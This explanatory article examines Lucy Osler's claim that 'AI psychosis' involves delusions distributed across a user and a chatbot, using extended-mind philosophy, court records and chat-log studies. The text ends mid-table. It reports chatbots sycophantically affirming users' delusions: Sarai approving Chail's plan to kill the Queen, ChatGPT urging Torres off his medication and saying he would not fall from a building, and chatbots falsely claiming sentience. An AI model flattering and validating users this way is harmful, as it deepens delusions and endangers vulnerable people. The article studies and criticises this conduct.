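# Hallucinating with AI: Lucy Osler's account of "AI psychosis" as delusion built jointly by user and chatbot

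## Before 2025: how thinking can be spread across people and tools

In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues that some delusions people develop while using AI chatbots belong to the person and the chatbot together. She calls these "distributed delusions", meaning false beliefs, memories and stories about oneself that arise in their exchanges and are sustained by them. Her argument takes its vocabulary from psychiatry and its account of the mind from a line of philosophy that began a quarter of a century before ChatGPT.

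### Delusion, psychosis and "AI psychosis"

The DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. The World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-11, uses much the same wording but excludes beliefs that are normal in the person's culture. A hallucination is seeing, hearing or otherwise sensing something that is not there, with the full force of ordinary perception. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, compared the reported chatbot cases with these definitions and found delusions in most and hallucinations in few.

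Psychosis is harder to define. It usually means a state of lost contact with reality, typically with delusions, hallucinations or both. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) note that the main manuals mostly leave the word undefined. They also criticize the standard definition of delusion because it makes it difficult to tell a delusion from a superstition, a religious experience or a conspiracy theory. Osler's earlier paper uses the terms more loosely. "Delusion" also covers milder beliefs that are detached from reality in people with no diagnosis, and "hallucination" sometimes means any thinking or perceiving that goes wrong. "AI hallucination" is also the popular name for a false statement that an AI system produces, such as an invented legal citation.

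Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and praise them whether or not they are right. It comes partly from training. Developers have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model towards the answers that scored well. Au Yeung and colleagues explain that raters prefer answers that match what they already believe. In one test they cite, of mathematics and medical questions, models gave up a correct answer to fit a user's mistaken one at a rate of 14.66%.

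"AI psychosis" refers to delusions or other psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen with heavy chatbot use. It is a media label, not a formal diagnosis, according to Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). Osler is among those who have since criticised the term.

The idea behind the label goes back to the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023 asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. Østergaard had no verified cases, but had tried ChatGPT and had a "gut feeling" about it, as quoted in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Østergaard reasoned that a chat feels very much like writing to a real person, even though the user knows nobody is there, and that this dissonance might feed a delusion. In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard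 (2025) called the original concern speculation and by then suspected sycophancy instead, with the chatbot confirming a user's slightly improbable thought and the thought growing with each round.

The term "AI psychosis" is newer than the idea it describes. In August 2025, Dolan (2025) used a different name for the same thing in *ChatGPT psychosis?*. The following month, O'Toole (2025) told a linguists' mailing list in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder* that the term had "emerged recently".

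### Otto's notebook

Osler draws on a theory of mind best known from *The extended mind*, a short paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998). They start with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in the imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time to pick the button. Players use the button to find out whether a shape will fit as well as to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. They think we would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, and the only reason not to count it is that it lies outside the skull, but whether that matters is the point in dispute.

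The parity idea is that when a part of the world does a job we would call cognitive without hesitation if it happened inside the head, that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from processing to belief with a story about two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, since most of a person's beliefs are in memory without being thought about at any given moment. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, and that his belief was in the notebook.

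Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative explanation that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook and learns the address itself by looking it up. They argue that this adds an unnecessary step. Nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her memory, and Otto uses his notebook as constantly and with as little thought as she uses her memory.

The paper also describes Twin Otto, who matters more for delusion than the first Otto. He is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but some time ago he wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he will walk there. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Twin Otto has a false belief that Otto lacks, although nothing in their heads differs. An error recorded in a tool can therefore be the person's own. Twin Otto's error is still not a delusion, because a delusion persists despite contrary evidence, and he would presumably correct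 the entry on finding no museum. The thesis also does little to explain hallucination in the strict sense, because Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences may be determined entirely by what is inside the head.

They do not let every source of information in. Four features make Otto's case a clear one:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without it where it would be relevant.
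- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts what he finds there automatically.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

They have doubts about the fourth, since people may pick up beliefs without ever endorsing them. A tourist who opens a guidebook only once fails the test. In 1998 they thought the Internet would also fail it for nearly everyone, unless a person were unusually reliant on computers, good with them, and trusting.

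Otto can lose the notebook or leave it behind when he showers. Clark and Chalmers answer that Inga sleeps and sometimes drinks too much without losing her beliefs. Their test is whether the information is generally there when its owner needs it.

### Tools that do not copy the brain

Parity encourages a search for similarities between notebooks and neurons, but a "second wave" of theorists, among them Richard Menary and John Sutton, did not require such similarities. In their view, a tool can extend thinking because it does something the brain does badly or cannot do at all. Osler gives an example from Evelyn Tribble's work on the Globe Theatre, where actors had to remember an enormous number of parts at once. The stage space, props and written plots helped them do this, though none of these resembles organic memory. Without them, it would have been nearly impossible. Heersmink (2017), in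 *Distributed selves*, describes how bartenders under pressure set out differently shaped glasses in the sequence of the orders so they don't need to remember it.

Once likeness is no longer the test, a yes-or-no answer becomes hard to defend. Osler sides with those who say that thinking is always entangled with its surroundings and that the useful question is how far. The philosopher Richard Heersmink has supplied a way of measuring this. The 2017 paper lists eight dimensions, and Heersmink, in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, describes a closely similar set as all matters of degree. Osler sets Otto's notebook against the metro map of someone visiting a city for a few days. Run through the eight dimensions, the comparison looks like this:

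| Dimension | Otto's notebook | Visitor's metro map |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and intensity of information flow | Two-way: Otto writes and reads all day | One-way, a few times a day |
| Accessibility | Always on him | In a bag or on a station wall |
| Durability of the link | Years | Days |
| Trust | He acts on entries without checking | High, though the visitor may check the signs |
| Transparency in use | He consults it almost automatically | The visitor has to stop and study it |
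| Ease of interpretation | His own words | An unfamiliar system of lines and colours |
| Personalisation | Every entry is his | The same for every passenger |
| Cognitive transformation | He remembers what he otherwise could not | It helps with a few journeys |

The notebook scores higher than the map on nearly every measure in the table. But the table doesn't record accuracy, and the map is quite possibly the more accurate of the two. Trust here means how much the user relies on the information, whatever its quality, so a tool can score at the top of the scale and still be full of mistakes.

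### Remembering with other people

Clark and Chalmers already suspected that people could do for one another what the notebook does for Otto. They mention an unusually interdependent couple, and a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals. Psychologists had been studying something similar, called transactive memory, in which members of a close group come to rely on one another to remember things. They divide up what each will remember and later combine their memories.

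Heersmink reproduces a conversation between a long-married couple trying to name two shows they once saw. The wife cannot think of the title but recalls that John Hanson was in one of them. This prompts the husband to say "Desert Song", which the wife recognises at once. Both had forgotten the title, and each supplied what the other lacked. An investigator who studied either of them alone could not fully explain how they reached the answer.

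People form stories about themselves in a similar way. Osler draws on the philosopher Regina Fabry, who describes how people work out their self-narratives in everyday conversation. A friend's questions draw attention to one part of an episode and away from another, and a wince or a laugh changes how the speaker judges what they did. By the end, the speaker may have a different account of a quarrel or a divorce, one that the friend has helped to shape.

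People usually remember better together, since they add detail and correct each other. They also make each other more confident in what they remember, whether or not they are right. Two partners who share a false memory can, without intending any harm, make each other more certain of it than either would have been alone. In gaslighting, one partner deliberately tries to make the other distrust their own memory or judgement, and exploits the same dependence that helped with "Desert Song".

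### Cloud-Otto and the AI extenders

Digital tools score well on most of Heersmink's dimensions. They are portable and personal, and they hold far more than a notebook. Some already help patients. SenseCam, a small camera worn around the neck, takes pictures throughout the day, and Heersmink reports that reviewing the pictures helps people with memory disorders hold on to their autobiographical memory.

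Robert Clowes, another philosopher who wrote about this idea, asked what happens when Otto moves his notebook to the cloud. Cloud-Otto keeps a list of his favourite places in New York in an app and has relied on it for years. Then, without telling him, the company changes its free subscription to show a top ten of popular locations instead of his own list. He keeps visiting the places on the list, believing they are his favourites, when a business has chosen them for him.

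Cloud-Otto still meets the first three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, because the app is always there, it is easy to use, and he accepts what it shows. He fails only the fourth, which they were unsure about, because he never endorsed the new entries. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe information that somebody slipped into his notebook, but declined to give a general answer. They suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If the app is part of Cloud-Otto's memory, the company has altered his memory. The change is so hard for him to notice because he still trusts the app.

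José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold applied the idea to artificial intelligence in 2019. Their "AI extenders" are tools that use AI to give a person a new cognitive ability and that work as part of that person's thinking. Their examples include software that tags and sorts a user's experiences for later recall, and a device that picks up what a user failed to hear. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, describe a taxi driver who always has a navigation app running and follows it without question. She gets around the city expertly with the app but has almost no skill without it.

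By this definition, an extender does not act on its own. Telakivi and colleagues distinguish a person extended by a tool from a team of two agents, and place AI extenders in the first category. Hernández-Orallo and Vold saw risks in AI extenders, including manipulation, loss of privacy and the decline of abilities that people stop using. A chatbot fits the definition less well than a navigation app does, because its users also talk to it as a companion.

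### The coupling objection

All this assumes that a tool can be part of someone's thinking, not just something they use. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa deny this in several works, including "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", a chapter in Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010). They accuse Clark and Chalmers of wrongly inferring that an object is part of a cognitive process from the fact that it is causally coupled to that process. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature of the room, but the bending doesn't extend into the room. Adams and Aizawa joke that, if asked why a pencil thought that two and two make four, Clark would have to say it was coupled to a mathematician. They add that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas ink on paper has meaning only because people have agreed on it.

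If they are right, Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook until he reads it. Likewise, a chatbot could provoke a delusion and reinforce it for months, but the delusion would still be in the user's head.

The charge is partly wrong, because Clark and Chalmers based their case on what the notebook does for Otto, not on coupling alone. That is why the guidebook fails their test. Clark answered the pencil example by pointing out that a single neuron does not think either, and the question is whether a part belongs to a system that does. He also observed that picturing a Venn diagram is surely thinking, even though its overlapping circles mean what they mean by convention.

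But an argument based on what the notebook does depends on how much detail one includes in describing it. Unlike a notebook, human memory blends episodes together and is best at recalling the first and last items on a list. Clark and Chalmers call such differences shallow, while Adams and Aizawa think they are what the science of memory is about. It is hard to see a neutral way to decide between these views.

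The second wave cannot use this defence because it has given up the claim that tools resemble brains. Menary replies that the objection assumes a thinker who is already complete inside the skull before a tool is added. In long multiplication on paper, writing and carrying the digits are steps of the calculation, and for most people no calculation remains without them. This is the best of the replies, but it applies most clearly to activities. Holding a belief is not obviously an activity with steps, though building one up over weeks of conversation might be. A defender of distributed delusions would do better to start with that process than with Otto's stored address.

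Heersmink's dimensions do not settle the dispute. A critic can accept all eight but say they measure how heavily a mind inside the head relies on things outside it. Philosophers call this view of the mind embedded cognition. For some purposes the choice between the two accounts makes little difference. On either one, the taxi driver cannot find her way without her app. Telakivi and colleagues, who ask when people with AI extenders are morally responsible, observe that a person's agency depends on the tool either way.

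## August 2025 to February 2026: Osler's argument that delusions can form between user and chatbot

Osler posted her paper as a preprint in August 2025, while philosophers were arguing over what to call a chatbot's mistakes. Errors such as Google's advice to put glue on pizza are popularly called "hallucinations", but critics object that a language model perceives nothing.

Some of them prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true. A language model produces probable text without checking it against the world, so the label fits its correct answers too, as advocates of the term wrote in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan replied that bullshitting is as human an activity as hallucinating. They thought better metaphors were "hallucinate" and "confabulate",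 which means to fill gaps in memory with invented material without meaning to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, rejected all three terms, even as metaphors, because they think chatbots shouldn't be compared with the human mind.

Osler shifts the question from how AI hallucinates "at us", by producing false statements, to how people come to hallucinate "with" AI, which she says she means literally. The failure is in a person's remembering or believing, which she thinks can include the tools the person uses to do it. Her claim does not attribute mental states to the chatbot. In an interview with Nautilus, *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), she agreed that calling a chatbot's factual errors hallucinations isn't very helpful.

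Osler writes that readers who dislike the word "hallucinating" may treat it as playful and provocative and read the paper as a case for distributed delusions. That is the better reading, since nearly all her examples are beliefs or memories. In one of the few about perception, a person on hallucinogenic drugs hears knocking and asks a chatbot what to do, and the chatbot replies as if the knocking were real. The reply might make the sound seem more real, but the person was already hearing it before asking the chatbot.

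### The argument in steps

Osler does not number her premises. Set out in order, they run roughly as follows:

1. Remembering, believing and telling one's own story can be spread across a person and the tools or people they rely on. How far depends on how closely the two are integrated.
2. Some people rely on chatbots closely enough for this to happen.
3. A process spread across a person and a chatbot can go wrong because the chatbot adds an error, or because the person brings one and the chatbot affirms it and builds on it.
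4. People experience chatbots as something like other people, so a chatbot's agreement can make a false belief feel shared, and therefore real.
5. So some delusions arise and persist across a person and a chatbot, and these are unusually hard to shake.

The claim about agreement explains why such delusions would be strong. It doesn't help show that they are distributed, and someone who thinks all beliefs are in the head could accept it.

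### LLM-Otto and the Yankee Museum

Osler's example of a chatbot introducing the error is LLM-Otto, a character based on Clark and Chalmers's Otto. Instead of a notebook, he relies on a chatbot that stores his past conversations and reminds him of his favourite places in New York. He always has it with him and trusts it, it tailors its answers to him, and it lets him remember what he otherwise could not. One day it lists the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist, among his favourites, and Otto looks for it all over Manhattan. Osler then supposes that the chatbot also generates a photograph of him at the museum, and he comes to remember having been there.

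Osler argues that Otto now remembers his own past differently, which is more than believing something false he was told. Her argument has some merit. When a stranger recommends a museum, Otto can ask himself whether he has ever been there. When the chatbot "reminds" him of a visit, he has no separate memory to check, because he relies on the chatbot for that. This difference matters for anyone trying to help him, because correcting the chatbot's records would do more good than arguing with him.

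But this doesn't establish that the false memory is partly in the chatbot. A faked photograph could mislead someone who had never used a chatbot, and we would say the resulting memory was in that person's head. Osler also doesn't discuss that a notebook entry stays the same until somebody changes it, whereas a chatbot composes a new answer each time and may leave the museum out tomorrow. Unless the system has saved the invention, there is no stable record to count as Otto's belief. If Otto gives up on the museum after failing to find it, he is no more deluded than Twin Otto.

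(Osler's example of an ordinary chatbot error, incidentally, is the answer that 3,821 is a prime number. It is one.)

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

In Osler's main case, the false beliefs came from the user. On Christmas morning 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow with the safety catch off, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. The judge in *R v Chail* set out the history in detail before sentencing him (Hilliard, 2023).

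Chail had visited Amritsar with his family in 2018, and said that the massacre there by British troops in 1919 had angered him. He told a psychiatrist that he conceived the plan in early 2021 to give his life a purpose. That spring he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and several branches of the armed forces, in some cases to get closer to the royal family. He thought he had begun to believe around April that he was a Sith Lord, a kind of villain in *Star Wars*. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas". He also looked for a gun on the dark web, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow.

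He joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, on 2 December. He called his companion Sarai and had long conversations with it. On 5 December he said he was an assassin and asked whether Sarai still loved him. On 11 December he said he would probably die, and Sarai replied that his purpose was to live. Two days later he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and Sarai said it did not think so. On 17 December he named the Queen as his target. On 22 December he asked about acting earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he said he would die the next day. Sarai answered that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

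Osler quotes more enthusiastic replies, in which Sarai was "impressed", called the plan "very wise" and told Chail he was "very well trained". She cites the sentencing remarks, but they do not contain those lines. She also leaves out evidence in the remarks that one of Sarai's replies helped to stop Chail, though others had encouraged him. He told police that he gave himself up because he remembered Sarai's words about his purpose being to live, and Hilliard accepted this.

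Three psychiatrists gave evidence. Nigel Blackwood, for the prosecution, did not think Chail had been psychotic, though he thought the app's supportive replies might have strengthened Chail's intentions. The other two, Dr Brown and Dr Hafferty, thought he had been psychotic. Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and had become so no earlier than September. He sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, beginning in Broadmoor, a high-security hospital.

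Osler says the delusion was distributed across Chail and Sarai because the app was on his phone, responded to him personally, and had his confidence. Those are some of Heersmink's eight dimensions of integration. On all eight, the evidence is more mixed:

| Dimension | Evidence about Chail and Sarai | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Long two-way conversations | High |
| Accessibility | On his phone | High |
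| Durability | Just over three weeks | Low |
| Trust | He sought its advice on timing, but asked how much of its love was a lie | Mixed |
| Transparency in use | He said it felt like talking to a real person, but sometimes stopped to question what it was | Mixed |
| Ease of interpretation | Ordinary conversation | High |
| Personalisation | He created Sarai, and it responded to what he told it | High |
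| Cognitive transformation | He already had the target, the motive and the weapon | Low |

Osler remarks that in earlier times Chail might have worked out his plans in a journal. He did keep one, in the form of a draft email that he said he started around the time he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police. That email is the closest thing in the case to Otto's notebook.

The plan also predated the chatbot by most of a year. Hilliard found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill, that his illness did not produce it, and that his psychosis later came to centre on what already preoccupied him. The assassination plot therefore can't show a delusion forming between user and chatbot, but at most one that the chatbot helped sustain. This doesn't refute Osler, since she chose the case as one where the user supplied the false beliefs.

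Another of Chail's beliefs suits Osler's argument better. Hilliard found that Chail had the delusion that he was communicating with an angel through the app, and that he expected to join Sarai after death. Chail told Brown that this reunion was "quite a big motivating factor". The belief depended on the app and developed over the weeks he used it. But it had an older source, a female voice that Chail said he had heard since childhood. After his arrest, he told doctors he believed the voice and the app were the same person.

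### Why agreement makes a belief feel real

Osler thinks chatbots differ from earlier tools because they have a "dual function". A chatbot is a cognitive artefact, an object people think and remember with, as Otto does with his notebook. It is also a "quasi-Other", something people experience as if it were another person even when they know it is not. Chail used Sarai to think through his plans and also asked it whether it loved him.

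The second role matters because people depend on each other to tell what is real. When Osler hears a ringing noise, she asks her partner whether he hears it too, in case it is her tinnitus. If someone denied seeing the mug in front of her, she would doubt either her eyes or their ability to understand each other. People also check their interpretations this way, for example by describing a quarrel to a friend to find out whether they have understood it correctly. Philosophers call this confirmation intersubjective validation. Osler argues that a chatbot's replies can feel like such validation, so that a private belief seems to be shared by someone else.

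A chatbot is poorly equipped to give real confirmation because often its only information is what the user has said. Osler gives the example of asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to get a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude treats the "difficult family situation" as fact and suggests talking to her mother, looking into Swiss law or hiring a lawyer. A human lawyer might begin the same way, but would soon ask for documents.

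People can also share delusions in cults and among conspiracy theorists. Osler says this usually takes effort because a person has to find a group with the same beliefs, whereas a chatbot is always available and tends to agree. She told Nautilus that other people also have their own connection to the world and their own perspective, while in a chat the user is always at the centre. One objection to her account is that cult members clearly share a belief because each of them holds it, whereas a chatbot's user is the only believer unless one attributes beliefs to the chatbot, which Osler does not.

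The two roles Osler gives the chatbot, as part of the user's thinking and as someone who confirms it, also conflict. Another person's agreement counts as confirmation because it comes from outside. If Otto writes in his notebook that his plan is a good one and later reads it back, he has confirmed nothing. So the more a chatbot is part of the user's own thinking, the less its agreement should count as a second opinion. Osler's best reply is to model the chatbot on a spouse, since long-married couples both supply each other's missing memories and confirm them. But unlike a wife who recognises "Desert Song" because she was at the show, the chatbot only seems to have shared the experience.

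### From belief to action

Psychiatrists have long observed that people with delusions often don't act on them. Eugen Bleuler, who coined the word "schizophrenia", remarked that none of his patients who believed they were generals had ever tried to behave like one. Karl Jaspers described patients as living in both a delusional world and the ordinary one, and mostly acting according to the ordinary one. Osler asks why Chail was different. She suggests, while calling it speculation, that Sarai's agreement may have moved his belief from a private world to one that felt shared, where acting on it made sense.

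The timing is strong evidence against this. Chail had applied for jobs near the royal family, looked for a gun and bought a crossbow before he first opened Replika, so he was already acting on his beliefs without anyone's agreement. Sarai might still have affected the last step, since he asked it about going early and hoped to join it in death. But by his own account, Sarai also gave him the reason to stop.

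### Did the chatbot sustain the belief or share it?

Osler's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that a chatbot sustains a belief to the claim that the belief is distributed across chatbot and user. Many things sustain beliefs without being part of them. A man who reads the same newspaper every day may owe his politics to it, but we don't say that his opinions are partly in the newspaper. This is the coupling objection again, and showing that user and chatbot score high for integration does not refute it.

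Clinicians have described much the same facts without taking this step. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose an "amplification spiral" in which a chatbot mirrors the user's language, produces content tailored to that user, and agrees with the user's claims without testing them against reality. They even say AI may "co-construct" delusional ideas. In their account, the exchange shapes what the user believes, but the belief could still exist only in the user.

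To go further, Osler needs cases where user and chatbot work out the delusion together, as the couple worked out the title of the show, so that neither contribution would make sense without the other. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* interprets her this way, emphasising what a chatbot adds that a brain lacks, such as endless patience and instant help in turning events into a story. The record of Chail's chats contains little of this, since he supplied the story and Sarai mostly approved. Osler herself writes that "we might imagine" Sarai going further and suggesting new strategies. Eugene Torres, who came to believe he was trapped in a simulation after talking to ChatGPT, looks like a better example, though Osler mentions him more briefly.

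Events after Chail's arrest also pose a problem for Osler's argument. In February 2022, by then in Broadmoor and presumably without the app, he told staff that three male figures he used to see had gone and only Sarai remained. According to Hilliard, Sarai disappeared only after doctors started him on antipsychotic medication. If the conversations had been part of the delusion, one would expect it to weaken when they ended. Osler could reply that a belief may form between two parties and then survive in one of them, as a couple's shared memory survives when one of them dies. That is plausible, but it changes her claim from one about where the delusion was located to one about how it formed.

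Osler has a fallback argument for readers who reject distributed cognition. Even if chatbots only give people false information, she says, over many conversations that information affects who people think they are and what they take to be real. This argument gives up the thesis in the paper's title but keeps nearly everything else, including the account of why a chatbot's agreement is so persuasive.

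### The journal version and the limits of better chatbots

*Philosophy & Technology* published the revised article on 11 February 2026, according to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*. The subtitle changed from the preprint's "AI Psychosis as Distributed Delusions" to "Distributed Delusions and 'AI Psychosis'", which no longer equates the two. The new abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *When AI Becomes a Co-Author of Your Delusions*, drops Chail's name and describes "AI psychosis" as a label that people sometimes use for extreme examples. It also changes what users and chatbots construct together from "our beliefs, narratives, and our realities" to "our sense of reality", which is closer to Osler's later work with Nielsen. The article still discusses LLM-Otto, Chail and Torres, according to ScienceBlog's *When Chatbots Join the Delusion*.

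In both versions Osler accepts that guardrails, fact-checking and less sycophancy would help, but she doubts that they will be enough. A chatbot can check the capital of France but not whether a user's mother is hiding money or who was to blame for a break-up, and often there is no plain fact to check. It has to trust much of what users tell it. Osler told Nautilus that nobody who says they are nervous about tomorrow's presentation wants to be asked whether they are sure and have looked at their calendar.

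This argument is convincing for the inheritance and the break-up, but less so for Chail. A chatbot doesn't need to know about a user's private life to question his claim to be a Sith assassin, or to refuse to discuss when to kill the Queen. It can also withhold agreement without knowing the truth, by saying that it has heard only one side. Osler is right that no chatbot could catch every false belief about a user's life, but chatbots could still catch many of the dangerous ones.

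Osler also worries about commercial incentives, and the journal article adds an example that is not in the preprint. OpenAI designed GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic than its predecessor. Users complained that it was "cold", and the company soon announced that it had made the model "warmer and friendlier". In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an essay for The Conversation, Osler concluded that companies will not put users' wellbeing ahead of revenue, and that it might be better to ask why people are lonely enough to want a machine to confirm their reality. In the Nautilus interview, she said of the sycophancy that OpenAI had "quietly dialed it back up". But the company had announced a change of tone, and a friendly chatbot can still disagree. Osler expected OpenAI to say that it could keep the model agreeable without making it fully sycophantic, and she was waiting to see.

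## 2025 and 2026: what cases, chat records and clinics show

Patients put technology into their delusions long before there were chatbots. Some believed that radios, televisions or satellites controlled them, and nobody thinks the radio helped to work the idea out. A person can have a delusion about ChatGPT in just the same way. To tell whether a user and a chatbot built a delusion together, one would need to know three things:

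- Who introduced each new element of the belief?
- Did the chatbot elaborate on the belief, or only agree with it?
- Did the belief fade when the person stopped using the chatbot?

Answers in Osler's favour would show that the chatbot helped to form the belief, but not that the belief is partly in the chatbot. If the belief faded after the conversations ended, that would support her account more than its persistence would count against it, since a belief formed in the conversations can outlast them.

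### Eugene Torres

Kashmir Hill told Torres's story in The New York Times in June 2025. Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, had been using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice when he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer simulation. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality.

ChatGPT told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed inside false systems to wake them up. It advised him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and see less of other people. He asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he fully believed he could, and ChatGPT answered that he would not fall. Augustin and colleagues list this kind of reply among the most alarming in the reported cases.

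Torres raised the subject, but ChatGPT gave him a special role in it and a programme for escaping. This is much more than the approval Chail got from Sarai. Whether the belief would have faded without the chatbot is unknown, because Torres kept using it. When he began to suspect that ChatGPT was lying, it said it had manipulated him and twelve others. He believed this too, and came to think instead that he was in contact with a sentient AI. ChatGPT supplied much of the material for both beliefs.

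Torres's case supports Osler's view better than any other, though ketamine complicates it. The drug can cause dissociation and psychotic symptoms by itself, and Torres was already taking it. If the extra ketamine caused most of the harm, the chatbot is still partly to blame, but for giving dangerous medical advice rather than for helping to build a delusion.

### The patient at UCSF

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first clinical case reports on "AI psychosis". It describes a 26-year-old woman treated at the University of California, San Francisco. She was a medical professional and understood how AI chatbots worked. According to PsyPost, she took antidepressants and stimulants for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never been psychotic before, though her family had a history of mental health problems.

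After a long spell on call with little sleep, she came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself for her to find. The idea was hers, but ChatGPT gave her apparent evidence for it. It listed his supposed "digital footprints", wrote about tools for "digital resurrection" and assured her that she was not crazy, although it also warned her that it could not replace him.

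Doctors admitted her to hospital and gave her antipsychotics, and the delusions cleared. She later stopped the antipsychotic and went back to ChatGPT. After another period of poor sleep, the delusions returned.

The relapse doesn't show whether the belief depends on the chatbot, because she had resumed the conversations, stopped the medication and slept badly, and any of these could have contributed. She also found the newer version of ChatGPT "much harder to manipulate", which makes sycophancy a less likely explanation for the relapse than for the first episode. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who wrote the report, calls the general difficulty a "chicken and egg" problem. Some patients with psychosis use chatbots a lot, and doctors don't know how the two are connected.

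### Twenty cases from the news

In March 2026 Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues published a synthesis of 20 cases reported in the media in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. Augustin and colleagues, who include Morrin, list its recurring themes as spiritual awakening, AI sentience and romantic attachment. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), an earlier version had 17 cases, which Morrin's team found in news articles from April to June 2025.

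The news reports include some clear examples of a chatbot adding to a belief. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who later killed his mother and himself, asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. It reported references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. When his mother got angry that he had switched off their shared printer, ChatGPT described her reaction as "aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset". Soelberg was already suspicious, but ChatGPT supplied the symbol and the explanation for his mother's anger.

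Journalists look for dramatic stories, and a case is more likely to reach them if the chat logs are shocking. The 20 cases can therefore show that chatbots sometimes elaborate on delusions, but not how often.

### Nineteen users' chat logs

The most detailed evidence comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They used a survey and the Human Line Project, a support group, to collect chat logs from people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. After excluding logs that were not in English, could not be processed or showed no evidence of delusions, they had 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for sycophancy.

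The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient". Google's Gemini 3 Flash then checked every message for these codes, using the three preceding messages as context. By this count, over 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, and over 45% of all messages, including users', had delusional content.

Both categories are broad. Sycophancy includes summarising what the user has just said, as a good therapist also does. Chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages. Delusional content includes talk of awakening and AI consciousness, and chatbots' false claims about their own abilities. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. More worryingly, chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages.

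The rates are probably also too high. The researchers checked Gemini's coding against the majority view of three human raters and found 77.9% agreement overall, but most of its errors were overcounts. In 280 randomly chosen checks, Gemini found the behaviour 49 times and the human majority only 25 times. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users without delusions, so we can't tell from it whether this much flattery is unusual in long conversations.

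The logs are more useful for showing how the conversations worked. Chatbots often restated a user's idea, extended it and told the user it had enormous implications. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. One user started out writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

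One chat log contains a text that worked much like Otto's notebook. A user asked for a ritual text that would preserve the chatbot's personality between sessions. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into conversation after conversation, revising it along the way. The chatbot replied that the text had caused "emergent behavior". Unlike LLM-Otto's imaginary museum, this jointly written text was a lasting record, and both the user's belief and the chatbot's replies drew on it.

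### Who leads whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used what appears to be the same group of 19 users to ask whether delusional messages from one side predict delusional messages from the other. In their model, each delusional message gives a push towards more of them, and the push then decays exponentially. For a user's next message, the calculation is:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + (strength × remaining push from the chatbot) + (strength × remaining push from the user's own earlier messages)

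A matching equation covers the chatbot's next message. The model estimates a strength and a half-life for each of the four kinds of influence:

| Influence | Strength | Half-life, in turns | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
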